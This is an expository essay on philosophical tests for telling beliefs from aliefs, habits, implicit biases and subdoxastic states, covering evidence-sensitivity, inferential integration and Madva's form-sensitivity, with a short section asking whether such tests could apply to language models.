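# How to tell beliefs from simpler mental states, and whether the tests apply to AI systems

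## Belief, alief and habit: the cases that call for a dividing line

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. Beliefs also guide action and, together with a person's aims, explain what the person does. The two roles usually go together, so someone who thinks the ice on a pond is thin will say so and will skate warily. But much human behaviour comes from states such as habits, gut reactions and automatic associations, which guide action in a similar way but seem too crude to count as beliefs. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling beliefs from these simpler states, and researchers have recently begun to run versions of these tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

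We need a test for belief when a person sincerely says one thing but acts as if the opposite were true. The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. A newspaper reporter watched one visitor grip the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent middle. Even visitors who walk out to the middle can feel vertigo and the urge to get off. Yet Gendler (2007) points out in *Alief and Belief* that they must believe the glass will hold, since nobody who really doubted it would willingly step onto the walkway.

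Schwitzgebel describes two invented cases in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his usual way to work will be closed for a month, and realises at once that he must take another route. But he drives towards the bridge the next morning and again the day after, and he never allows extra time for the longer journey. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equal intelligence across races compelling and argues for it with conviction. But on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her, and a good remark from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student. The bias also affects her grading. She may be aware of all this and be trying to change.

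Gendler considers several ordinary explanations that would make these cases less interesting. A card player who bluffs acts against her beliefs on purpose, but the visitor on the glass is not trying to fool anybody. A self-deceived parent resists admitting what she believes about her child's crime, whereas the visitor readily says that the walkway is safe. The visitor is not unsure either, since she does not step off feeling lucky to have survived. The remaining explanation is forgetting, which fits Ben, who remembers the email when he sees the bridge. An example from Gendler's own life is harder to explain that way. She had left her wallet at home in New Haven and borrowed cash from a friend in Baltimore. While thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet with her, she began to search her bag for it so she could put the cash away. By her account, she was fully conscious at that moment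 that the wallet was in New Haven. This is one anecdote, told from memory, but most people could supply another like it.

### Which of the two is the belief?

Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, presents the puzzle as a clash between two truisms, that people say what they believe and that their beliefs guide what they do. Both are fine as rules of thumb, but the conflict cases show that they cannot both be part of what belief is. He describes the person in such a case neutrally, as having two "belief-like states", one behind what she says and consciously judges and the other behind the rest of her behaviour, and asks which of them are beliefs.

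Philosophers have given almost every possible answer, and Schwitzgebel sorts them. Aaron Zimmerman and Gendler would say that Juliet believes what she judges on reflection, and that her bias is some other kind of state. David Hunter would say that her conduct shows what she believes, so she does not believe in equality. Darrell Rowbottom would say that she shifts between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler that she holds both at once, despite the contradiction. Schwitzgebel concedes that none of the five wrote about exactly these cases. He himself thinks that a plain yes or no is a mistake. He compares Juliet to a computer that almost never crashes except just after a print job. Whether to call it "stable" depends on who is asking. Similarly, it is right to say that Juliet believes in equality when the issue is which side she will take in a debate, but not when a black student wants advice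 about taking her class.

Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, gives a practical reason to ask whether Juliet's bias is like a belief. If it is, good arguments might dislodge it. If it is something else, arguments may only draw her attention to it and motivate her to work on it by other means. Madva cares less about which states get the name "belief" than about whether states like Juliet's bias differ in kind from ordinary beliefs. That second question is more useful because experiments can provide evidence on it.

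### Alief, habit and their neighbours

Philosophers disagree about how much a state needs, beyond taking something to be true and guiding action, to be a belief. In one long tradition, which H. H. Price called the modern view, to believe something is simply to be disposed to act in certain ways. A common version is that a person believes a claim if she is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the claim were true. A person who wants to live would back away from the middle of the Skywalk if the glass were unsafe, so on this version backing away counts towards a belief that she is in danger. A defender can restrict the test to bets and high-stakes choices, where the visitor's conduct does match what she says. Gendler accepts that such repairs could make the theory fit the cases, but objects that it would still misdescribe what moves people to act.

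Gendler coined the word "alief" for the other state on the walkway. She defines a typical alief as a mental state whose content is a cluster of associated parts: a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Something in a person's surroundings or her own thoughts activates the cluster, whether or not she notices. On the Skywalk, the parts are the look of a cliff edge, fear, and the motor routine of retreat. The alief makes retreat more likely, but a determined visitor can still walk on. Gendler also counts a standing tendency as an alief, so a person whom a glass floor would frighten has one even while she sits at home. People also have aliefs when nothing goes wrong. Stepping onto a wooden porch activates associations too, but they agree with the belief that the porch is solid, and that belief is enough to explain the step.

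The same reaction also seems different from a weak or part-time belief. Price wrote about people who avoid walking under ladders until they have a train to catch, and then do so without a qualm. He called their attitude a "half-belief", which a person throws off when circumstances change. Gendler doubts that anyone can throw off the reaction to the glass. She imagines a glass bridge over a chasm, with her child in danger on the far side. She would cross, entirely certain that the bridge was safe, and still shudder. The reaction does not look like imagination either. People can imagine nearly anything at will, but they cannot summon or dismiss an alief at will. Nobody faults them for imagining what they know to be false, whereas someone who alieves danger while believing herself safe has a mismatch she would be better off without.

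It is less clear whether alief is a single state. Gendler credits Andy Egan with the worry that it is only a bundle of a thought, a feeling and an impulse that happen to occur together. She replies that needing three words to describe a state does not make it three states, and that the bundle may come first, with belief and desire as later refinements of something like an infant's undivided response to its mother. Her reply shows how alief could be basic, but not that it is. The conflict cases would need explaining on either account.

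A habit is a tendency to respond to a cue that persists when the person no longer wants the result of the response. For example, the start of the working day prompts Ben to take the old road, although it leads only to a closed bridge. Habits and aliefs overlap. Gendler allows for aliefs with no obvious feeling in them, and her own hunt for the wallet would count as a habit on most definitions. But habit is defined only in terms of cues, responses and results, so an experimenter can apply the definition to a rat without deciding what the rat feels.

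An implicit attitude is an automatic evaluation or association, which psychologists measure with speeded tasks rather than by asking people. The best known of these tasks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*, is the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words or pictures under different pairings. In Madva's example, Madeleine reads on a computer about a man named Bob, who volunteers at an orphanage and helps the elderly. She says that she finds him agreeable, but the screen has also been flashing words such as "hate" and "disgusting" too briefly for her to notice. If she interviewed Bob for a job, she would sit farther from him and make less eye contact than with another candidate. Madva based the story on a real experiment, but that experiment measured only performance on a timed association task; he added the seating distance and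 eye contact with other studies in mind. The word "implicit" also makes it easy to go beyond what was measured, because it can refer to a kind of measurement or to the process behind the result, and a score on a speeded task doesn't establish what sort of state produced it. Neil Levy, in *Neither fish nor fowl* (2015), argues for a new category, "patchy endorsements", which have some of the links to other thoughts that beliefs have, but too few and too irregular to count as beliefs.

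Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses the remaining term, "subdoxastic", for states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. English speakers who have never studied grammar can tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, but they cannot say how they know. Stich supposes that their beliefs about grammaticality depend on stored information about the rules of the language. If so, the states that store it are subdoxastic, because the speaker has no conscious access to them and they feed into only a narrow range of beliefs. The speaker, unlike Juliet, has no conflict between these states and what she says.

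### What separates primitive states from sophisticated ones

Three properties recur in these debates as markers of belief. A state has evidence-sensitivity if it tends to change when the evidence for it changes, as the visitor's confidence in the walkway would if an engineer told her the glass had cracked. It has inferential promiscuity, Stich's phrase, if it readily combines with many other states, on any subject, to yield conclusions. It has form-sensitivity if it responds to the logical structure of a thought and not only to the concepts in it, so that "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason" have different effects.

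Gendler calls alief more "primitive" than belief because an alief activates behaviour directly, whereas a belief needs to combine with a desire. Other animals also have aliefs, and Gendler thinks children develop them before beliefs. Marley-Payne starts from the idea that a reflex is too crude to be a belief, and explains the sophistication of belief as responsiveness to the environment and to information the person already has. A primitive state can still be important. If Gendler is right, alief does more to manage behaviour from moment to moment, and belief less, than philosophers have usually supposed.

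Madva proposes form-sensitivity as the benchmark for belief because he wants a test that is neither too loose nor too strict. A test as loose as "taking the world to be a certain way" would let in perceptions and imaginings. Requiring beliefs to yield readily to evidence would rule out beliefs in infants and animals, as well as adults' dogmatic convictions. The other two markers arguably presuppose form-sensitivity, so a state without it would be primitive by all three. But a form-sensitive state can still fail another marker. For example, a stubborn conviction can be sensitive to exactly what a piece of contrary evidence implies, yet persist because the person finds fault with the evidence.

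### Language models and the same question

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how such models are built. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". How it processes these tokens depends on billions of numbers called weights (Keller and Eisenmann use the broader word "parameters"). During training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training, also called fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights for more specific purposes, using, for instance, examples of instructions properly followed, human raters' preferences,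 or practice at writing out reasoning before the answer.

When people use the finished model, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, but the context varies. The context is the text the model has to work with: the prompt (the user's question or instruction), any documents that come with it, and whatever the model has written so far. The model turns each token of this text into a list of numbers, and successive layers revise the lists based on earlier text. The numbers produced along the way are called activations. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A claim can therefore influence a model's output either because training left it in the weights or because the user put it in the context.

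Suppose a user asks a model about a bridge and it answers that the bridge is closed, but a moment later it plans a drive across town for him that goes over the bridge. This is Ben's case again, with two differences. First, Ben's talking and driving are separate kinds of behaviour, and the human puzzle relies on that separation. A language model's answers, plans and commands to other software all come out as tokens, so for a model the contrast has to be between stating a claim when asked and relying on it in some further task. Second, nobody doubts that Ben has beliefs, and the only issue is which of his states they are. A mismatch in a model might mean that one of its states is a belief and the other something simpler, but it might also mean that the system has no beliefs at all. A marker that philosophers devised for sorting a believer's states may not be able to distinguish these possibilities.

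## Arguments for evidence-sensitivity and inferential promiscuity

Gendler used the glass walkway to argue that beliefs must be sensitive to evidence, and Stich used a speaker's unspoken knowledge of grammar to argue that beliefs must combine freely in inference. On both arguments, what a person sincerely says and consciously judges is belief, and the states behind her automatic behaviour are something else. Marley-Payne replies that evidence-sensitivity and inferential promiscuity both come in degrees, and that no degree of either one separates beliefs from other states in this way.

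### The argument from evidence

Gendler argues that belief aims to track the truth, so it is "subject to immediate revision" (quoted in Marley-Payne) when a person's total evidence changes. The state behind the trembling on the walkway does not change this way. The visitor may hear from the staff that the glass is strong, watch other people cross it, and tremble as much as before, so Gendler concludes that the state is not a belief. The visitor's opinion that she is safe does meet the condition, because she would give it up at once if she learned of a crack. The condition concerns total evidence because one worrying report need not overturn an opinion that much other evidence supports.

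Gendler's second example leaves less room for hidden doubts. She sets her watch five minutes fast. When it shows 9.45, she remembers that it is fast and believes without doubt that the time is 9.40, but seeing the dial still makes her tense up and hurry. The trick would be useless if her feeling of urgency adjusted to her knowledge that the watch is fast.

Spaulding, in *Beliefs and Biases*, quotes Gendler as saying that aliefs change with habit, whereas beliefs change with evidence. Gendler accepts that someone who crosses glass floors every day may stop trembling, and describes this change as the growth of new associations.

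There is a gap between the first two steps. Gendler's first step is about how beliefs ought to change. The second is about what happens to the trembling in fact, and a state can fall short of a norm that applies to it. Helton's *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* gives an argument that would help to close the gap. If a person believes something and has strong evidence against it that nothing else defeats, then she is rationally obliged, other things being equal, to revise the belief. But people are obliged to do only what they can do, at least for obligations of this kind. So anyone who believes something must be psychologically able to revise the belief in response to such evidence. Helton's condition is easier to meet than Gendler's, since a stubborn person may have an ability that she doesn't use. It is also harder to test, because an observer who sees that someone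 has not changed her mind must still work out whether she could have.

### The argument from inference

In an argument that Marley-Payne retells, Stich imagines a linguistics student whose mind stores a rule of English grammar, p, and uses it whenever she understands a sentence. For example, p might be a rule about which earlier noun a word like "himself" can refer to. She has concluded from her research that if p is true, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. Together, p and this conclusion imply in a single step that Chomsky is mistaken. But if someone asks her whether he is, she says she doesn't know, and she may add that she doesn't know whether p is true.

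If she had read p in a journal and accepted it, she would have drawn the conclusion easily. The stored rule has the same content as the opinion she would have formed from the journal, so they must differ in what each can combine with. Stich thought that a person's beliefs form a network in which inferences can lead from every belief to almost any other, and that the stored rule is outside this network. He also thought that a person has conscious access to exactly the states inside it, meaning that she can report them when asked or judge them true when she considers the question.

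Marley-Payne accepts Stich's verdict about grammar but denies that other unspoken states are like stored grammatical rules. He also suspects that Stich was arguing in the opposite direction, taking it as obvious that beliefs are states people can report and offering inferential integration as a reason to find that category interesting. If so, Stich's example would not persuade anyone who doubted that people can report all their beliefs.

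### How much sensitivity to evidence?

Marley-Payne gives the name "intellectualism" to the view that only the states behind speech and conscious judgement are beliefs. To argue for it from evidence, an intellectualist has to specify how sensitive a belief must be. He considers four conditions:

1. A belief must be sensitive to all the evidence.
2. It must be sensitive to evidence in a unified and systematic way.
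3. It must be open to immediate revision when the evidence changes.
4. It must be sensitive to some evidence.

He argues that ordinary opinions fail the first three conditions and that a good deal of unspoken skill passes the fourth.

His first case, taken from Robert Stalnaker, is a baseball fielder called Bob. After watching the ball leave the bat, Bob can run to the right place and catch it, but he cannot say where it will land. If someone reliable told him the coordinates, he could repeat them. So what Bob can say about the landing place is sensitive to testimony but not to what he sees, even though what he sees is excellent evidence.

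Rich, who eats a lot of meat, is the reverse. He says there is nothing objectionable about it, and no description of cruelty in the meat industry changes what he says. A visit to a slaughterhouse would change it, even though he would see only what people had already described to him. A teenager called Sam responds to testimony, but only from some people. He would change what he says about getting a good job if his friends told him the market had become tougher, but not if his family did. Marley-Payne adds that Sam sincerely calls his parents reliable and still ignores them. So an intellectualist who takes people at their word can't say that Sam secretly thinks his parents unreliable and is responding sensibly to the evidence as he sees it.

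In the last of these cases, Thomas is taking a course in set theory. He has seen conclusive proofs that there are different sizes of infinity, but they confuse him at first, and he comes to believe the result after reading them several times. Marley-Payne links the case to what social psychologists call belief perseverance, in which people keep an opinion after losing the evidence for it.

These cases are not equally strong. A defender of Gendler could say that Thomas does not really have the evidence until he understands the proofs, and that Bob has no opinion about where the ball lands until someone gives him the coordinates, so he has nothing to revise when he sees it. Rich's case is harder to explain away because he understood the descriptions. If the visit affected his feelings without adding to his evidence, then something other than evidence changed an opinion that he states and defends,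 which is just as much a problem for Gendler.

An intellectualist might restrict the claim to considered judgements, the ones a person can support with reasons. In reply, Marley-Payne imagines Malcolm, a businessman whose snap assertions about people are more accurate than the judgements he reaches on reflection. Marley-Payne also cites two experiments. Halberstadt and Levine asked basketball experts to predict the result of a game, and those who had to analyse their reasons first did worse overall than those who did not. Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people to predict how long their own romantic relationships would last. Accurate prediction isn't quite the same as sensitivity to evidence, but these people had evidence, and analysing it seems to have made them use it less well. Marley-Payne grants that reflection does better on other subjects, such as advanced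 science.

Unspoken states can meet the remaining condition, the fourth. Bob's run to the right spot depends on what he sees of the ball. People also learn from perception where the light switches are in a familiar building, and they reach for them without looking, though they could not picture where the switches are. Even the states in the original conflict cases may meet the condition. Ben would turn back at the diversion signs, and we can suppose he would stop taking the old road after a few mistakes. The visitor on the walkway might stop trembling if she jumped up and down, threw herself against the sides and saw that everything held.

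Gendler could describe the last example differently, by saying that jumping on the glass builds a new habit. It would be hard to decide between the two descriptions by watching the visitor, because every jump gives the visitor both evidence that the glass is strong and practice at standing on glass. To separate the effects of evidence from those of practice, one would need a reaction that changes after a single informative event, or one that stays the same through many repetitions until they become informative.

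### How much integration?

Inferential promiscuity raises the same problem of degree, and Marley-Payne distinguishes two versions of the requirement. Strong integration counts a state as a belief only if it can combine in inference with all the person's other beliefs, while weak integration requires only that it combine with enough of them. He does not require the states to be like sentences. For example, he counts it as an inference when someone works out whether a painting will fit between the fridge and the oven by picturing them.

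Strong integration excludes too much. Maya finds her way round Brussels with a mental image of its streets, which she consults consciously and trusts. The image contains a lot that she could not put into words. If she learned in an urban studies course what percentage of the city is green space, she could state the figure but could not use it to correct the image. She would then have two conscious bodies of information about the same city that she could not fully combine.

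An intellectualist could reply that mental images are not beliefs. Marley-Payne then turns to a spelling example, which he credits to Lawrence Powers. Many people get stuck if you ask them for a four-letter English word ending in -ENY, but they can answer at once if you ask them how to spell "deny". They may also easily produce "many", "tiny" and "pony", and they know how to spell "puny". What they know implies that for each of the five vowels there is an English word ending in that vowel followed by -NY. But they cannot draw this conclusion until someone mentions "deny", even though all the information is of a kind that people can report.

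Marley-Payne has two replies to the objection that this is a passing failure of recall, and that strong integration should only rule out permanent barriers in the way the mind is built. First, some theorists, including Peter Carruthers, think that the mind consists largely of separate modules. If they are right, there are permanent barriers between reportable states too, and on this reading nobody has any beliefs. Second, the ordinary thought that beliefs feed into inferences doesn't support a claim about the hidden structure of the mind. The second reply seems right, but the spelling case still differs from Stich's. In the spelling case, one question about "deny" is enough to bring out what the person knew all along. Stich's linguistics student would need somebody to teach her the rule, and she would then have a new opinion alongside the stored rule.

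If beliefs need only be weakly integrated, more states count as beliefs than the intellectualist wants. Marley-Payne's main example is a rally between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal in the 2006 Wimbledon final. Federer hit three backhands down the line, which kept Nadal on that side of the court. He then hit two hard shots to the other side, which forced a weak, short return, and won the point with a sharply angled shot. Against a slower opponent, he could have tried to finish earlier. To play like this, he had to combine what he knew about Nadal and about his own abilities with what he could see of the ball, too quickly for conscious deliberation. Marley-Payne argues that calling this mere practical knowledge doesn't settle the matter, because whether practical knowledge involves beliefs is part of what is in dispute.

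The Federer example shows that unspoken states can combine with a lot of other information, but all of it was about tennis. Stich's word "promiscuity" suggests combining with information on any subject, and it is less clear that unspoken states do that. If only the number of connections mattered, the stored rules of grammar might also qualify, since they have to work with information about thousands of words. Weak integration avoids that result by counting only connections with other beliefs, but to apply it we must already know which other states are beliefs. Ben's case is better for Marley-Payne, because a state that Ben would disown combines with his errands and his appetite. In Marley-Payne's version, Ben brings his dry cleaning because the old route passes the shop, and he changes course if he fancies a bagel.

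Marley-Payne concludes, for practical reasons, that all sufficiently sophisticated states that guide action should count as beliefs. We can often tell what evidence-sensitive states a person has from her surroundings, and we can change them by showing her something new. States with many inferential connections are useful to know about because they affect what she does in many situations. One reader objected that some beliefs have no effect on action. For example, two people might disagree about whether ordinary causes really produce their effects and yet behave alike in everything except what they say. Marley-Payne answered that he counts the states behind speech as beliefs too, and that he disagrees only with those who count nothing else.

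### Frankish and Schwitzgebel on the argument

In one of two commentaries published with the paper, Keith Frankish agrees that neither kind of state is more sophisticated, but he thinks Marley-Payne draws the line between them in the wrong place. Juliet's egalitarian view can guide her actions as well as her speech, since she might campaign for fair grading policies and follow them herself. Her bias can also affect what she says, for instance when she is off her guard and remarks that a student is not very bright. Ben's story supports this second point, because the state he disowns also affects what he says. In Schwitzgebel's original telling, the new route would take Ben right past the dry cleaner's, but he overlooks this and talks his spouse into collecting the cleaning.

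Frankish therefore distinguishes states by how they guide behaviour. A reflective state guides behaviour by becoming a conscious thought, as when Juliet recalls her view about equality and acts on it. A non-reflective state does so by default, without becoming conscious. He thinks both are beliefs, so Juliet's beliefs contradict each other. To explain why the contradiction survives, he suggests that the two beliefs belong to separate systems of inference, and that a belief needs to be integrated only with others in its own system. He also thinks the distinction matters in practice, because reflective beliefs usually respond better to argument and change faster, so someone who wants to alter Juliet's behaviour needs to know which kind is causing it.

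Marley-Payne accepts that contradictory beliefs need explaining, but he doubts that two systems are enough. What people say can conflict with what they picture, their considered views with their snap judgements, and their sincere statements with what they do without thinking. He prefers to say that a person believes something relative to a task. For example, Ben might believe that the bridge is closed relative to the task of telling people about his journey, but that it is open relative to the task of driving. Frankish replies that a basic division into two kinds allows finer distinctions within each. Frankish's view also gives a definite reason why the contradictions last. The task-based account fits more cases, but it needs a limit on what counts as a task, or any inconsistency could be treated as a pair of beliefs for different purposes.

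In his commentary, Schwitzgebel is more sympathetic to the conclusion but sees a gap in the argument. Even if neither side of the mind responds perfectly to evidence, the side that speaks and reflects might respond much better than the other. He thinks intellectualists now need to explain this difference in a way that accounts for Marley-Payne's cases. He doubts this will be easy, because a large psychological literature suggests that people often use reasoning to defend conclusions they reached in other ways.

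He then considers other arguments for intellectualism. It fits the intuition that Juliet really does believe in equality, although it can be just as natural to say that deep down she doesn't. It suits philosophers of language, who tend to treat sincere assertion as decisive. It may also help people change, because someone who is told that her beliefs are good but her reactions lag behind is less likely to become defensive. Schwitzgebel thinks these considerations roughly balance, so he bases his choice on importance. He argues that "belief" is central to how we understand ourselves, so we should keep the word for what matters most, and that how people live matters more than what they say. Marley-Payne adds that the victims of bias also have a stake in the choice, and that they may resist bias better if they can call it a discriminatory belief.

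This last argument is about how best to use the word "belief". Two people could disagree about that and still agree on which of Juliet's reactions respond to evidence, how fast they respond, and to what kind of evidence.

### A new category, or a continuum?

Levy, who classes biases like Juliet's as patchy endorsements, relies on both markers. Spaulding reports that he sees evidence-sensitivity and inferential promiscuity as "two sides of the same coin". A belief that it is raining will combine with the wish to stay dry and with the belief that wet roads are dangerous, because beliefs respond to what other states imply. Juliet's bias allows some transitions like these. She can go from seeing who is speaking to expecting a poor answer, but her view that the races are equally intelligent does not block the transition. Levy accepts that there may be no sharp boundary between a patchy endorsement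 and a belief. He also thinks the category matters morally, and that we should respond differently to someone who acts on a biased belief than to someone who acts on a patchy endorsement.

The continuum objection is that ordinary beliefs are patchy too. If patchiness marks off a separate category, every belief should respond to evidence and combine with other states noticeably more widely than any implicit attitude does. David Lewis described having three opinions about the town where he lived: Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. They cannot all be true, but he could use any two together without noticing a problem. Nomy Arpaly's example of Solomon is harder for Levy. Solomon grows up thinking that women cannot reason abstractly, and after a year at college among women who do it all the time, he still thinks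 so and says so openly and consciously. Spaulding also cites experiments in which implicit biases do respond to some kinds of evidence. If the least responsive opinions rank below the most responsive biases, the two groups overlap and Levy has no gap in which to draw his boundary.

Levy could say that Solomon's opinion has become so unresponsive that it is no longer a belief. That is hard to accept, because Solomon would defend the opinion if anyone challenged him, and when we call someone's prejudice stubborn, we are normally criticizing what they believe. Levy could also say that beliefs are usually more responsive than biases, even though the ranges overlap. That is plausible, and it is enough for many practical purposes, but a researcher who has measured only how responsive a single state is cannot always tell whether it is a belief or a bias. Beliefs and biases might still differ in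 other ways, such as whether people are aware of them or can control them.

The category of alief faces a similar challenge. Eric Mandelbaum, who thinks that implicit biases are beliefs, poses a dilemma about what an alief contains. If it has propositional content, it represents something as being the case and can serve as a premise. But an unconscious belief can do that too, and it can also be automatic, charged with feeling and quick to produce action, so "alief" would be a new name for a state that psychologists already recognised. If an alief is only a cluster of associated items, Mandelbaum argues, it cannot explain what people do. Thinking "poisonous" and then "mushroom" is not the same as thinking that a mushroom is poisonous, and a person needs the second thought to know what to avoid. A chain of associations would not explain why the visitor backs away from the glass and not from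 the guard beside her.

The first half of the dilemma is a serious problem for Gendler, who leaves it open whether the representation in an alief is propositional. The second half is weaker when perception can supply the target. A person who flinches from a ball moves away from it, and it seems unnecessary to credit her with a premise about the ball. Fear of a visible drop could work the same way. A reaction that depends on reading a label and applying it to one of two bottles is much harder to explain this way, because the person has to connect the warning with the right bottle.

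Some philosophers would keep alief but apply it more narrowly than Gendler does. Marley-Payne says his argument leaves room for a narrower category, because many of Gendler's examples involve states too crude to count as beliefs on his account. Albahari (2014) defines alief by biological function and thinks it is a real category that explains less than Gendler claims. She judges case by case, so someone with a phobia of heights and someone who merely hesitates at the edge of a glass platform may need different descriptions, even if both say the platform is safe.

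### Leaving the question open

Schwitzgebel calls these in-between cases, in which an accurate description neither ascribes nor denies the belief but sets out the person's dispositions in more detail. His commentary adds the example of a man who sincerely says that his dead friend is in Heaven, but whose emotions don't really fit with that. On this approach, we no longer use the markers to decide whether a state counts as a belief. We could describe the man fully by saying which of his reactions change with evidence and which do not.

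Gendler rejects this description for her own cases. Schwitzgebel's first examples of in-between belief were people who are gradually forgetting something, have not thought it through, or vary with context and mood, whereas the visitor on the walkway is certain throughout. Gendler seems right about the visitor, whose trembling is a small part of a pattern that otherwise fits with belief in her safety. Her objection is less convincing for Juliet, whose bias shows throughout her dealings with students. The in-between description suits Juliet better, though it doesn't explain why her reactions divide as they do.

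Spaulding also wants to put the question aside, at least for now. Using Peter Railton's list of fourteen typical features of belief, she finds that the two sides in the debate over implicit bias disagree mainly about two of them. One is whether biases respond to relevant evidence. The other is whether they remain stable when the evidence has not changed, more like a person's cholesterol level than her heart rate. The same two features come up in other debates. People with Capgras delusion say that impostors have replaced their relatives, but most never report the relatives missing, and philosophers disagree about whether people with the delusion believe what they say.

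She thinks both answers about implicit bias have problems. Those who deny that biases are beliefs tend to assume they know which evidence is relevant. Those who say that biases are beliefs usually loosen the concept, for example by allowing beliefs that operate only in some contexts. But calling something a belief was attractive because it helped us judge whether it was rational, predict what the person would do and work out how to change it. A looser concept makes all of this harder.

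Her own proposal is to first find out exactly what a state represents. Suppose a woman says that the 2020 US presidential election was fraudulent, and court rulings and recounts don't change her mind. She seems insensitive to evidence, but part of what she thinks is that there was a massive cover-up, and she would change her mind if Donald Trump and the news channels she trusts told her the result was legitimate. Or suppose a man says that pit bulls are dangerous but is relaxed around pit bull puppies. He seems inconsistent, but he was thinking only of dogs whose owners have neglected them and raised them to fight.

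Biases can differ in the same way. Spaulding, drawing on earlier work with Guillermo Del Pinal, distinguishes three kinds of link between a group and a trait. The trait may simply come to mind when the person thinks of the group, the link may be statistical (for instance, that most of the group have the trait), or it may be causal, so that the trait explains other things about the group. Suppose one person thinks empathy causes women's readiness to become mentors and carers, while another thinks most women are bad at maths and men are less likely to be. Women's higher marks in maths would count against the second view. But figures showing that most women are not especially empathetic would not directly contradict the first, because the person could say that something had prevented the trait from showing. Evidence about innate dispositions would matter to the first view but not the second.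 A researcher who used the wrong evidence could easily conclude that either bias was insensitive to evidence.

Those who think that biases are beliefs would then have to show that most biases are statistical or causal, while their opponents would have to show that most are only a matter of what comes to mind. Spaulding thinks that neither side has shown this. For example, asking people to imagine someone who defies a stereotype gives them no information about how common a trait is or what it causes. So if their bias then returns after a few hours or days, this does not show that it is insensitive to relevant evidence.

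Her proposal needs a safeguard. If we can adjust a state's content after seeing which evidence fails to change it, we can make any stubborn reaction look reasonable. A researcher would have to determine the content independently and predict in advance which evidence will change the state. In the walkway example, whether the visitor is ignoring evidence depends on the content we assign to her alief. Gendler includes both "long long way down" and "Not a safe place to be!" The staff's assurances do not contradict the first part, which is true. If the visitor trembles because she sees the drop, she can keep trembling without ignoring any evidence.

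## The argument for sensitivity to logical form

Ordinary opinions are often less sensitive to evidence, and less freely used in inference, than Gendler and Stich expected beliefs to be. Madva concludes that these two markers are too strict for infants and animals, and even for adults, whose beliefs can be unconscious or cut off from the rest of their thinking. The loosest test, "taking the world to be a certain way", is too broad because it also counts perceptions and, he says, elaborate imaginings as beliefs. Perceptions are the better example, because someone who imagines a dragon in the garden does not take the garden to contain one.

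Madva proposes a requirement between these extremes, form-sensitivity, under which a state must respond to a thought's logical structure, including what it says about whom. Responding to meaning isn't enough, because even a crude state might respond to the meanings of single words. Madva cites a prediction by the psychologists Roland Deutsch and Fritz Strack that someone may hear "Most Arabs do not support terrorism", agree with it, and still come away with a stronger automatic link between Arabs and terrorism, because the sentence puts the two words close together. Such a link would depend on the meanings of those two words but not on the "not". *The Rational Dynamics of Implicit Thought* (Karlan 2021) lists a version of this effect among the findings about automatic attitudes, but Madva presents it only as a prediction.

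### Madeleine, Mason and John

Madva explains the idea with a story about Madeleine, who is daydreaming while her friend Theo tells her some gossip. She catches only the words "Mason" and "John". Theo may have said that John is a mason, or that Mason is a john (slang for a prostitute's customer). What she comes to believe depends on how she thinks Theo combined the two words.

In the first version, she decides that Mason is a john. She remembers that Mason is one of her closest friends and concludes, with dismay, that one of her closest friends is a john. Her belief about the friendship has responded to the content of the new thought about Mason, not just to the appearance of his name.

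In the second version, she can't accept the news. She thinks that none of her friends would do such a thing, so Mason doesn't, and she accuses Theo of spreading rumours. This may be irrational, since she may know that Theo is trustworthy, but her states still pass the test. She cannot consistently think that Mason is her friend, that none of her friends is a john and that Mason is a john, and she rejects the last because it conflicts with the other two. Her affection for Mason determines which thought she rejects, but she could not have seen that she had to reject one of them without responding to their logical form.

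In the third version, Madeleine starts from the thought that Mason is a john but mixes up the two words. She remembers that John is her friend, concludes that she has a friend who is a mason, and asks Theo whether John is a Freemason or works with stone. When Theo exclaims that John is not a mason, she realises her mistake and reasons correctly. Her states pass the test again, because the error came from distraction and disappeared once she paid attention.

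In the last version, Madeleine takes in the correction "John is not a mason" and remembers that John is her friend, but she still concludes that she has a friend who is a mason, and she asks again what sort of mason he is. The more often Theo denies it, the more firmly she treats John as a mason. She responds to "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason" in the same way, so at least one of the states behind her response is not sensitive to logical form.

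Now suppose that Theo really had said that John is a mason. The Madeleine who made a slip and the Madeleine who cannot be corrected would both sensibly ask what kind of mason he is. They differ only in how they would have responded to other statements. The second Madeleine would have asked the same question if Theo had said that John was not a mason, or that Mason was a john. Madva compares her to a broken clock, which is still right twice a day. The test is therefore counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what a state would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. A tester learns little from one sensible answer until she changes the logical form of what the person hears and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

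The last version is so strange that a reader may suspect something is wrong with Madeleine and not just with one of her states. Madva concedes this but thinks the strangeness helps his case. If healthy adults have automatic attitudes that follow the same pattern, anyone who calls those attitudes beliefs must suppose that people unconsciously reason as bizarrely as Madeleine.

### The two conditions

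Madva draws two necessary conditions from examples like these:

1. Different-different: a state is form-sensitive only if it responds in different ways to thoughts with different logical forms.
2. Same-similar: a state is form-sensitive only if it responds in similar ways to thoughts with the same logical form.

The last Madeleine fails the first condition. To illustrate the second, Madva imagines her exclaiming "A comedian, my granddaughter!" when she could as easily have said "My granddaughter is a comedian!" Anyone who understood both sentences but drew very different conclusions from them would be responding to word order rather than to the thought.

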